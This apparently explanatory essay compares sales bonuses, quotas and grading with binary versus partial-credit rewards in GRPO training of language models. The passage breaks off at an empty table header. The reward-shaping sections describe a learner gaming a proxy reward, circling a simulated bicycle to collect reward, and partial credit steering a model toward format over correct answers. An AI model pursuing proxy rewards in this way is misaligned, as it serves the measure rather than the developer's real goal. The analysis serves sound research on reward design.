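Paying for quantity can lower quality. To guard against this, Safelite made installers redo faulty windows without pay. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) hired inspectors to check factory work in secret, and found that workers produced more but did worse work once management paid for quantity. The effect was much stronger among workers whose base pay was a flat wage than among those already on piece rates.

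### A firm that replaced its bonus with a commission

In the closest thing to a direct test, Kishore, Rao and colleagues persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to change how it paid one of its sales forces (*Bonuses Versus Commissions*, 2013). Until September 2008, salespeople earned a lump sum if their territory met its quarterly quota. From October, they earned a commission on every sale above a lower quota. The company set the lower quota so that a territory exactly meeting the old one would earn the same as before. Because commission started only above a quota, the new contract was closer to the theory's debt contract than to pay that rises in a straight line from zero sales. The records cover 458 territories for 18 months on either side of the switch.

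Kishore and colleagues estimate that the switch raised sales per person by about 24%. This figure is hard to take at face value because every territory switched in the same month, leaving no comparison group, and the estimate ranges from 22% to 58% depending on the adjustments. Before any adjustment, average sales per person rose by 10%, in a market that had been growing at double-digit rates for a decade.

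The old quotas were also too high. Only 14% of salespeople met them, while 60% met the lower quota under the commission plan. In the theoretical example of sales quotas, a quota with a 14% chance of success drew little more than half as much effort as the best one. Average incentive pay also more than doubled after the switch, though it remained a small fraction of sales. The commission plan beat a cheap bonus that few people could earn, and a bonus with a better-chosen quota might have done better.

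The differences between territories are more convincing evidence than the average increase, because market growth would have lifted strong and weak territories alike. Sales rose by about 42% at the 10th percentile and by 15% to 20% near the top of the distribution. The theory predicts this pattern if the weakest salespeople had been too far below the old quota for it to affect them.

The bonus had the clear advantage of encouraging visits to doctors. Salespeople visited pharmacies, which placed orders, and doctors, whose goodwill mattered to the company later but earned the salesperson nothing at the time. Salespeople who had met their quota raised their doctor visits from 8.0 to 13.0 a day under the bonus plan, but cut them from 8.5 to 6.9 under the commission plan. The salespeople reported these figures themselves, and managers spot-checked them. The figures suggest that when salespeople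 reach a threshold and can earn nothing more from sales, they put some of their effort into other work that the employer wants.

### New sales or moved sales

A quota with a deadline also affects when salespeople book orders. They can hold orders back when the quota is out of reach, as in Holmström's example, or once they have met it. When they are just short of it, they can ask customers to buy early.

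*The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1998) examined the revenue of manufacturing firms. After accounting for ordinary calendar-year patterns, Oyer found that sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year and lower at the start of the next. He estimated that computer sales rose by 5.3% and then fell by 6.4%, while sales of office machines rose by 4.3% and then fell by 4.4%. Many industries had lower prices towards the end of the fiscal year, but this did not explain the whole pattern. Since the rise and fall nearly cancel, sales quotas seem mostly to have changed the timing of sales that would have happened anyway.

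But Oyer could not see the contracts, and a firm's total sales don't show when its salespeople are moving orders in opposite directions. Steenburgh had the contract and individual records for 2,570 salespeople at a large maker of office equipment from 1999 to 2001. They earned commissions, a bonus for each of the first three quarters and a larger bonus for the full year. To separate the contract's effect from customers' buying habits, Steenburgh used the sales of independent dealers, who had no reason to bunch sales at the end of a quarter.

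His first calculation used averages for each sales force and considered only the year-end. The result resembled Oyer's, with sales rising in December and falling by more in January. But peaks in March, June and September had inflated his estimate of an ordinary month. When he added the quarterly bonuses, the January dip offset 41% of the December peak. With individual records, the dip offset only about 10% of the peak and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so nearly all of the increase at this firm was new sales.

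Steenburgh suspects that customers kept salespeople from shifting the timing of orders. The dealers' sales also peaked at the end of quarters, probably because customers bought when their own budgets allowed. A salesperson who tried to delay such an order might lose it.

A pharmacy that restocks every few weeks is easier to influence, and Kishore and colleagues found that sales moved between quarters. The table shows their estimates as percentage differences from a territory's normal monthly sales.

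| Share of quota sold with a month left | Bonus: last month | Bonus: month after | Commission: last month | Commission: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| 67–100% | +16% | +3% | +10% | 0% |
| 33–67% | +5% | −11% | +5% | 0% |
| Under 33% | −27% | +18% | −17% | +8% |

Adding the two months together gives a rough measure of effort, since an order that only moved from one month to the other cancels out. Under the bonus plan, territories that had already met their quota showed almost no net change, so their collapse in the last month was nearly all timing. Territories within a third of the quota gained about a fifth of a month's sales, and the increase persisted. The next group down pulled more sales forward from the following month than it added, and the lowest group lost about 9% of a month's sales. The top and bottom groups each made up only about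 one territory in sixteen in a typical quarter.

The findings from the two companies are consistent if timing games depend on how easily the agent can move the result. Another quasi-experiment, *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, supports Steenburgh's conclusion. Nonlinear pay distorted behavior, but the extra output outweighed the distortion. The firm kept about two-thirds of the net gain, and fewer workers quit.

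### Estimated models and a test of one

Firms seldom try several contracts on the same people, so some economists estimate how much salespeople dislike effort and then calculate how those salespeople would respond to a different contract. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, used this method to study 348 salespeople at what appears to be the same office equipment company. The salespeople earned a salary of about $3,600 a month, plus 1.5% of their sales, $1,500 for meeting each of the first three quarterly quotas and $4,000 for meeting the annual quota. They earned a further 3% on sales beyond the annual quota.

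The model estimates effort from how a person's sales change with their distance from the quota. In the simulations, the actual contract brought in 20.8% more revenue than a pure commission of 1.5%, but the pure commission also paid less. When Chung and colleagues raised the commission until total pay was equal, the advantage shrank to 4%. This comparison is fairer, and a 4% difference is small for a model whose predictions miss actual sales by about 11% on average.

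They also simulated removing parts of the contract one at a time. Without the extra commission beyond the annual quota, revenue fell by 13.3%, and the best salespeople accounted for much of the loss. Without the quarterly bonuses, it fell by 5%, with the largest effect on the weakest group. The quarterly quotas kept salespeople on track for the annual quota, because someone who slacks in spring may find the annual bonus out of reach by December. Nobody observed these salespeople under any of the alternative contracts, so the results depend on how well the model describes the way people weigh effort against pay months later.

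Misra and Nair, in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, built a similar model for 87 salespeople at an American contact lens maker but made the opposite recommendation, to drop the quotas. The company did so at the start of 2009. Revenue then rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month, according to Rigoglioso (2011), who described the project for Stanford's business school. This was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group, but the rise came during a recession, so a lucky year is a less likely explanation.

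Chung and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the two contracts. The lens company stopped paying commission above a ceiling, and it raised the quotas of people who had sold well, so selling more made the next quota harder to reach. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, salespeople who were too far from the quota or too near the ceiling had little reason to work until the next period began. The office equipment company had no ceiling, paid more beyond the quota, and adjusted quotas based on the results of whole groups. The lens company's success is therefore evidence against caps and rising targets at least as much as against thresholds.

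### Distance from the threshold

Steenburgh's records cover the whole range, so they can be used to test the prediction that effort peaks near the threshold. The table shows how a salesperson's revenue in the last month of the year and in the month after differed from a baseline of about $71,000 a month.

| Share of annual quota sold by the end of November | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | +$92,000 | −$10,000 |
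| 92–100% | +$59,000 | −$11,000 |
| 67–92% | +$81,000 | −$11,000 |
| 33–67% | +$49,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0–33% | +$23,000 | −$3,000 |
| Nothing, or less after cancellations and the like | −$26,000 | −$6,000 |

The prediction roughly holds below the quota, where people with no realistic chance of the bonus added little or nothing, but it fails above the quota, because people who had already earned the bonus added the most. The extra commission on sales beyond the annual quota gives them a reason to continue, as Chung and colleagues' simulations also suggest. Another possible explanation is that a salesperson who is far ahead in November has a territory that is having a good year, which continues in December.

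At the pharmaceutical company, where nothing rewarded sales beyond the bonus quota, sales rose when salespeople were just short of the quota and fell when they were further below it or above it. The theory predicts this pattern for a bonus on its own, although the moved orders exaggerate the effect.

Individual quotas can put more people near a threshold. In Lab Manager's *What's the Right Kind of Bonus to Motivate Your Sales Force?*, researchers describe their field experiment at an Indian firm, where conditional bonuses were equally effective for all types of performers. This fits the theory if each person had a target within reach, but would be hard to explain if everyone had the same target.

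Fruit picking offers a cleaner measure of output because a picker cannot easily carry today's berries over to the next day. *Incentivizing Learning-By-Doing* (Graff Zivin, Kahn and Neidell, 2019) compared two contracts. Grape pickers earned a fixed wage up to a target and a piece rate beyond it, while blueberry pickers also received a bonus for reaching the target. With the bonus, performance bunched just above the threshold, and the bunching increased as workers gained experience. Graff Zivin and colleagues also found that the bonus led to considerable learning on the job among workers at all levels of productivity. A threshold can apparently affect how people develop even when they are not yet near it, perhaps because they expect to reach it. The two contracts covered different crops, so some of the difference may come from the work itself.

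Some people do not respond to rewards at all. In an experiment that UCLA Anderson Review describes, 500 online workers looked for ten typing errors in a newspaper excerpt. They earned a base payment for finding at least a quarter of the errors and a bonus for finding three quarters, with total pay between 10 cents and a dollar. Many found none. No group was paid per error, so the experiment didn't test whether that would have got them started.

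### Letter grades and pass-fail grades

Grades are a reward without money, and teachers choose how finely to divide them. Wellesley College, in Massachusetts, made first-semester courses pass-fail in 2014, but instructors kept recording letter grades that did not count, so researchers could measure students' work on the same scale under both policies. In *Making the (Letter) Grade*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana found that the recorded grades fell by 0.13 grade points, or about 23% of a standard deviation. Students had also moved into courses with harsher grading, a kind of sorting similar to the turnover at Safelite. After considering this and the possibility that teaching had got worse, the researchers concluded that the drop was consistent with less effort.

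Bloodgood, Short and colleagues (2009) studied the University of Virginia's medical school, which replaced letter grades with pass-fail grades in the first two years. The pass-fail class reported better well-being and did not differ significantly from the graded class in course performance, attendance or scores on national licensing exams. But hospitals used the numerical scores from those exams to select trainees, so students still had a graded reward for learning the same material. The study shows that dropping one graded reward does little harm when another remains. Because it compares different classes of students, it can't rule out small effects.

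For most students at a selective college, the pass line is also far below their expected performance. The theory predicts weak effort when a quota is set much too low, which fits the weaker effort at Wellesley. A pass line in the middle of the class might work better. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) develop this possibility in *Grading Exams*. They assume that students care mainly about their class rank, and show that broad categories such as A, B and C can often motivate them better than exact marks.

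Suppose a class has one strong student and one weak one, and the strong one always scores higher, even without working. With exact marks, neither can change the ranking, so neither works. Suppose the teacher gives letter grades instead. The strong student gets a B without work and has an 80% chance of an A with work. The weak student gets a C without work and has an 80% chance of a B with work. If the weak student works, the strong one can cut the chance of a tie from 80% to 16% by working too. If the strong student works, the weak one can raise the chance of a tie from zero to 16% by working. Both now have some reason to work, because letter grades hide part of the difference in ability.

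This is another exception to the informativeness principle, which is that rewards should use every signal about effort. Exact marks contain more information, but when students compete for rank, much of it only reflects who is more able. The result depends on students caring about rank and on the teacher choosing the categories well. In the example, a single pass line could motivate at most one of the two students.

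In *Rethinking worker motivation*, Asri and Asri (2026) summarize a large online experiment in which bonuses for top performers reduced productivity. The threshold for such a bonus depends on how well everyone else performs, so a participant can't know how much work it will take to earn one. Negative feedback also reduced productivity, while positive feedback had no measurable effect.

### Pupils near the proficiency line

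School accountability systems apply a threshold to teachers. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, the United States judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a set level of proficiency. On this measure, a school got full credit for a pupil who moved from just below the line to just above it, but none for a pupil who improved greatly and stayed below it, or for one who was already above it and improved further.

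In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared the test scores of fifth graders in Chicago's public schools after the No Child Left Behind Act came into force with those of earlier fifth graders with similar third-grade scores. They did the same for a local reform of 1996. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The lowest-scoring pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the highest-scoring pupils was mixed.

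Other things also changed in Chicago between cohorts, and Neal and Schanzenbach had data on test scores but not on how teachers spent their time. Still, a general improvement in schools would not easily explain the pattern, because it should have raised scores at the bottom of the class too. The required standard also differed between grades and years, and the gains shifted with it towards the pupils near the new line. This evidence supports the prediction more strongly than the sales records do, because the researchers could group pupils by their scores from before the reforms. It also shows a drawback that a single salesperson's quota does not have, since a teacher who divides a fixed number of hours among thirty children can respond strongly to a threshold by taking time away from those furthest from it.

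## The mathematics of learning from pass-fail and graded rewards

The proficiency line in Chicago's schools seems to have drawn teachers' attention towards pupils close to it. Training with a binary reward similarly concentrates learning on problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### One update under a binary reward

For a problem with success rate *p*, binary rewards have a mean of *p* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each wrong one an advantage of −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At a success rate of 10%, a correct rollout gets +3 and a wrong one −1/3.

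For each rollout, there is a direction in which the training program could move the model's parameters to make that rollout more probable. The update averages these directions, after multiplying each by the rollout's advantage. Correct rollouts make up a share *p* of the total, so their combined weight is *p* × √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which simplifies to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Wrong rollouts have the same combined weight with a minus sign. The update is therefore

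$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar{s}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average directions for correct and wrong answers. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive this formula for the average update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version for a single group. If *k* of *G* rollouts are correct, the factor in front is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. It is 0.5 for an evenly split group, 0.24 for one success in 16, and 0 if all the rollouts get the same reward.

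The size of the update depends on both the factor and the gap between the two average directions, which varies from problem to problem. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove only that the factor sets a ceiling on the size of the update, and that this ceiling falls to zero as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

A group of *G* rollouts has zero variance if all pass, which has probability *p*^*G*, or if all fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The table gives results for groups of 16. The last column averages the exact factor over all groups, counting zero-variance groups as 0.

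| Success rate | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Zero-variance groups | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 85% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 44% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.003% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.26 |

When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a developer who generates 16 answers to it usually gets no training signal from them. Larger groups help, but slowly. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the signal of an unlimited group takes 11 answers when the success rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%.

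They also applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Zero variance would occur in 44% of groups of 8, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. The model failed every attempt on 4% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7%.

### How far this resembles a sales quota

A bonus also has its strongest effect at an even chance of success, because the density of the noise is highest there. The match is exact when a single parameter controls the success rate through a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A small increase in the parameter then raises the success rate by *p*(1 − *p*) per unit. If a salesperson's luck follows a logistic distribution, the density at her quota is also *p*(1 − *p*), so a bonus of 1 gives her that marginal reward for effort. An estimator that subtracts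 the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation pushes the parameter with the same strength. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so its push follows the flatter curve √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The next table compares these with the earlier sales example, in which luck is normally distributed. Each figure is a percentage of its value at an even chance of success, and those for the two estimators assume unlimited groups.

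| Distance below the quota | Chance of success | Bonus, normal luck | Estimator without division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 61% | 53% | 73% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 14% | 9% | 30% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 7% |

But the signal reaches a model differently than it reaches a salesperson, because a model learns from a success only after achieving one. At a success rate of 0.13%, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no success, so most of the 7% in the bottom row would come from the few groups that contain one.

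Workers and models also differ when they easily pass the threshold. A salesperson far above her quota has little reason to work hard next month, and her sales may fall. A model that passes every time learns nothing more from the reward, but it keeps the parameters that let it pass, at least until training on other problems changes them. For a model, a threshold that is too easy therefore mainly wastes the developer's computing time.

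### What happens over many updates

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies where repeated GRPO updates lead. He includes the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, whose strength is β, and leaves out the limit on how far one update can go. He also assumes that each update finds the best possible model for the current advantages and penalty. The success rate after update *n* then obeys a simple rule, written here in terms of odds and without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

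$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

Each update multiplies the reference model's odds of success by a number greater than 1, so if the success rate settles, it must settle above the reference model's. This is Mroueh's main result. If the reference rate is 10% and β is 2, the rate rises to 37%, falls to 24% and settles at about 26%. It overshoots at first because successes are rare, so each one gets a large advantage. With a weaker penalty of β = 1, the rate settles at about 45%.

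Mroueh tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The theorem predicts a much larger rise. With his penalty of 0.1, the formula gives almost certain success even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand tries. Real updates fall well short of the ideal ones in the proof, and the model hadn't trained on the test questions.

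Because the formula multiplies the odds of success, odds of zero stay at zero. In the experiment, success rates that started at zero barely moved. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the same point about fine-tuning on correct answers when neither the model nor the engineer can produce any: "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint." However, Mroueh's formula treats each problem separately. In a real model, practice on easier problems can change parameters that also matter for harder ones, and this may lead to the first success on a hard problem.

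### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

Just as an employer can adjust a quota to suit the worker, a developer can choose problems to suit the model while still requiring a fully correct answer. Mahrooghi and colleagues do this with a second, smaller model called a selector, which predicts the standard deviation of the rewards the main model would earn on a given problem. Training usually uses the problem with the highest prediction out of eight candidates, but one time in five it uses a random candidate so that the selector also gets feedback on problems it underrates. The selector keeps learning from recent results, so its choices change as the main model improves.

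Mahrooghi and colleagues tested the method on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems: OpenMathReasoning (more than 3 million problems) and Polaris (about 50,000). The table shows accuracy on held-out problems and how many fewer training steps the method needed to match GRPO's final accuracy.

| Model | OpenMathReasoning: GRPO | With selector | Fewer steps | Polaris: GRPO | With selector | Fewer steps |
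|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% | 21.2% | 23.1% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% | 31.3% | 31.6% | 26% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% | 33.6% | 36.0% | 43% |

The comparison is fair on hardware, because both methods had eight processors and the selector occupied one of them. The gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the larger set also held across four random seeds, at 44.5% against 40.3%. On the smaller set, some accuracy gains are slight, and a rival method that records the model's past results on each problem did better for Qwen2.5-7B, at 38.9%.

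Another rival, Prompt Curriculum Learning, predicts each problem's success rate and picks problems near a target rate. On OpenMathReasoning it finished below plain GRPO for four of the five models. In the run that Mahrooghi and colleagues examined closely, it kept the average reward nearer to one half than their selector but produced more zero-variance groups. This can happen because a mixture of very easy and very hard problems also has an average reward of one half. The researchers tested only mathematics with right-or-wrong answers and left graded rewards to future work.

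A group with both correct and incorrect answers can still omit an unusual correct method. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and 2% of all its answers are correct by an unusual method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the chance that a group updates the model without containing the unusual method. In this example, the chance is 48% for a group of 2 answers, rises to 84% for a group of 8, then falls to 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. Such an update can make the common method more probable at the expense of the unusual one, because a binary reward treats all correct answers alike.

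Their remedy reduces the advantages on problems the model already solves often. With groups of 8, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. An even split gives the strongest update, but a developer who wants to preserve a model's range may prefer to give more weight to harder problems.

None of this helps with a problem the model never solves, which a selector will avoid. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model written advice when every rollout in a group fails, then let it try again. The model learns from the new attempts only if the verifier confirms that some succeed. After training on 4,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 46.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO. Written advice carries far more information than a score, but someone or something has to write it. Partial credit is an easier way to get a signal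 from failed answers, since it only needs a verifier that can tell one failure from another.

### What GRPO does to partial credit

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) extends the formula for the update to graded rewards by replacing √(*p*(1 − *p*)) with half the average size of the advantages. For the earlier group of programs that passed ten, nine, three and two tests, this factor is 0.43 under the binary reward and 0.49 under the pass-rate reward. Partial credit therefore changes the direction of the update for this group but hardly changes its strength.

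If all four programs had failed at least one test, the binary factor would have been zero, but the pass-rate factor would still have been close to one half. The main mathematical advantage of partial credit is that a group's rewards have zero variance only if every program passes the same number of tests.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this advantage risky. Suppose four rollouts score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation is about 0.017, so the best one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages, so an improvement of 0.04 has the same effect as the difference between total failure and complete success.

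The calculation preserves only the relative spacing of the scores within a group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they scored 0.84 and 0.80 or 1 and 0.

A larger bonus for solving a hard problem has no effect, just as doubling the rewards had none in the opening example. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this cancellation for a method that multiplies binary rewards by a different number for each problem. The multipliers do matter if training subtracts the mean but skips the division.

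Binary rewards limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can distort. In a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation always lies between 0.33 and 0.5, whereas graded rewards set no such minimum. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, when they trained models to recommend films, books and music from threads on the discussion site Reddit. They considered rewarding each title by the share of repliers who had named it. If one of a model's lists included a title that only one of 40 repliers had named, and its other lists included nothing that any replier had named, that title would get the same advantage as if all 40 had named it.

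One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with extra control over list length, did as well as a run with a binary reward for naming any suggested title. The paper therefore describes the amplification as a worst case, but still uses the binary reward because its scale stays within known limits.

### Estimators without the division

Several estimators avoid this by skipping the division by the standard deviation or by using one standard deviation for a whole batch of problems. The table applies them to both sets of scores, assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 for the batch. Each cell gives the advantage of the best rollout, then that of the other three.

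| Estimator | Scores 0, 0, 0, 1 | Scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | +1.88, −0.63 | +0.08, −0.03 |
| Subtraction of the mean only (Dr. GRPO) | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.03, −0.01 |
| Average of the other rollouts as baseline (RLOO) | +1.00, −0.33 | +0.04, −0.01 |

If rewards are not divided by the group's standard deviation, a small gain in reward produces a small update, and multiplying the rewards on one problem by ten gives that problem more weight relative to the others.

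The division also changes what training maximizes. Davis and Recht show that with a binary reward and no division, training maximizes the average probability of a correct answer. With GRPO and large groups, it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p* instead. On that scale, raising a success rate from 0 to 1% adds 0.20, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.02. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to progress near 0% and 100%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this scale, or any other, to the plain probability. But a model that solved every problem would score highest on either scale, so the choice affects the course of training more than its end point.

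In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with groups of 8, the division helped on hard problems. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so training on one problem could not affect the others, as it can in a language model. In tests on real models with binary rewards, neither method is clearly better. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* reports averages of 40.0% for GRPO and 39.0% for Dr. GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' MulFeRL experiments, GRPO scored 39.6% and Dr. GRPO 40.0%.

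Noise in the scores matters more with graded rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) includes a proof that when rewards are noisy, the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on a problem. Tightly clustered scores therefore give the least reliable updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a consistent result from an experiment in which a learned preference model scored the answers. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved both the quality and the variety of the answers, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also reports that removing the division made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all rollouts earn the same reward.

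Removing the division can also do harm when training adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model used the right format in 76% of its outputs with the division and in none without it, although accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them gave the best results, with 81% of outputs in the right format. The division therefore helps when it keeps one reward from dominating another, and the evidence against it is strongest for a single graded score with small, noisy differences.

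### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

The worry that a learner will pursue partial credit for its own sake is much older than language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, since each lap earned more reward.

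Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that extra rewards must take to rule this out. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can express how close the state seems to the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Moving closer to the goal earns a reward, and moving away costs the same amount if there is no discounting, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such rewards never changes which behavior is best. They also proved the converse. Any other form of extra reward can make a worse behavior optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

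The extra rewards still help a learner find the best behavior sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, adding the rewards has the same effect as starting with different estimates. A potential therefore works like prior knowledge about which actions are promising.

Writing a program is a task that ends, so the potential must meet one more condition. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to the potential of the final state minus that of the starting state, because the potentials in between cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the potential of the final state must therefore be zero. In his example, one ending is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, while another is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With little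 or no discounting, the learner will prefer the worthless ending.

The pass-rate reward violates this condition. It equals the binary reward plus an extra *m*/*K* for a program that passes *m* of *K* tests but not all of them. That extra reward remains at the end, whereas the theorem would require any credit for passing nine tests to be subtracted once the program was finished.

If a model can write a perfect program every time, doing so earns the maximum under both rewards. For models that fall short, the two rewards can favor different approaches. Suppose a cautious way of writing a program always passes nine tests out of ten, while an ambitious way passes all ten 60% of the time and only two otherwise. Under the pass-rate reward, the cautious way earns 0.9 and the ambitious way earns 0.68 on average. Under the binary reward, the cautious way earns 0 and the ambitious way averages 0.6.

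A developer who scores only complete answers can't fix this by choosing a better potential. All rollouts for a problem start from the same prompt, so a shaping reward that met Grześ's condition would add the same constant to each rollout's total, and GRPO would remove that constant when it subtracts the group's mean. The advantages would be identical to those from the binary reward, and the model would still learn nothing from a group of failures. Shaping that satisfies the theorem can help only if training gives separate credit to the steps within an answer. Any partial credit for finished answers that does help must therefore break the theorem's condition, which risks changing which policy is optimal.

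### Which reward is proportional to value

A binary reward can be a linear contract as well as a threshold one, because a linear contract pays in proportion to the value of the answer to the principal. Suppose a program that calculates tax is worth *V* to its user if it is fully correct, and nothing if it contains a bug. A contract that pays a fixed share *b* of that value pays *bV* for a correct program and nothing for any other, just as a binary reward does. A pass-rate reward is not linear in value here, because it would pay 90% of the full amount for a worthless program that passes 90% of its tests.

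In such a case, partial credit rewards a proxy, something the developer can measure and hopes is related to the goal. Davis and Recht's result implies that training with the binary reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, maximizes the average value of the model's answers. GRPO's division makes training follow that average less closely, because it gives some percentage points of success more weight than others, but the model still gains only by raising the probability of a correct answer.

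The classification reverses when parts of an answer are valuable on their own. If a model extracts ten facts from a document and the user can use each one, the share of correct facts is proportional to value, and a reward only for getting all ten is the threshold contract. Many tasks fall in between. A program with one bug may be a useful draft for a programmer who can find the bug but dangerous for a customer who can't. Tests can also miss errors, so even a binary reward is proportional to value only to the extent that the verifier is reliable.

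A proxy can be useful as a reward even if it has no value of its own. By the informativeness principle, an employer can benefit from basing pay on a signal that is worth nothing in itself, if it carries information about the worker's effort. Partial credit can have the same justification if a program that passes nine tests tends to share useful steps with one that passes ten. For this to work, the training update from partial credit has to point at least partly in the direction that raises the success rate.

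This can fail when the right format earns credit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1 and anything else earns 0. If the model never solves a problem but half the rollouts in a group have the right format, those rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, exactly as if half had been correct, so the whole update goes towards format. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the same tendency for hard problems on which the format is easy to follow.

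Whether partial credit helps therefore depends on the model's success rate as well as the quality of the proxy. When the success rate is near zero, the binary reward gives almost no signal, so even a loosely related proxy may be an improvement. When it is near one half, the binary reward already gives its strongest signal, in the direction the developer wants. Partial credit then adds little and can train the model away from the developer's goal.

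## Experiments on code: passing every test against the share of tests passed

Programming is a good place to check these predictions, because both rewards can be calculated from the same test results. A developer can train two copies of a model on the same problems and change only the scoring, so that one copy is rewarded only when its code passes every test and the other is rewarded for the share of tests its code passes.

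Contests for human programmers use both kinds of scoring, as *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team solved a problem only if its program passed every hidden test. The International Olympiad in Informatics splits each problem into subtasks with different limits on the input. A program earns points for each subtask whose tests it passes, so a correct but slow method can earn part of the score.

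### Two rewards from the same tests

Li and colleagues, who defined the binary and pass-rate rewards, also ran the most tightly controlled comparison of them. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from two public collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and tested them on 403 newer problems. Each run made 768 updates. For each update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, or about 786,000 programs per run. To isolate the effect of the reward, they used each batch for only one update, left out the penalty for drifting from the original model, and kept all other settings the same.

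| Model and method | Pass@1: binary | Pass@1: pass-rate | Pass@16: binary | Pass@16: pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
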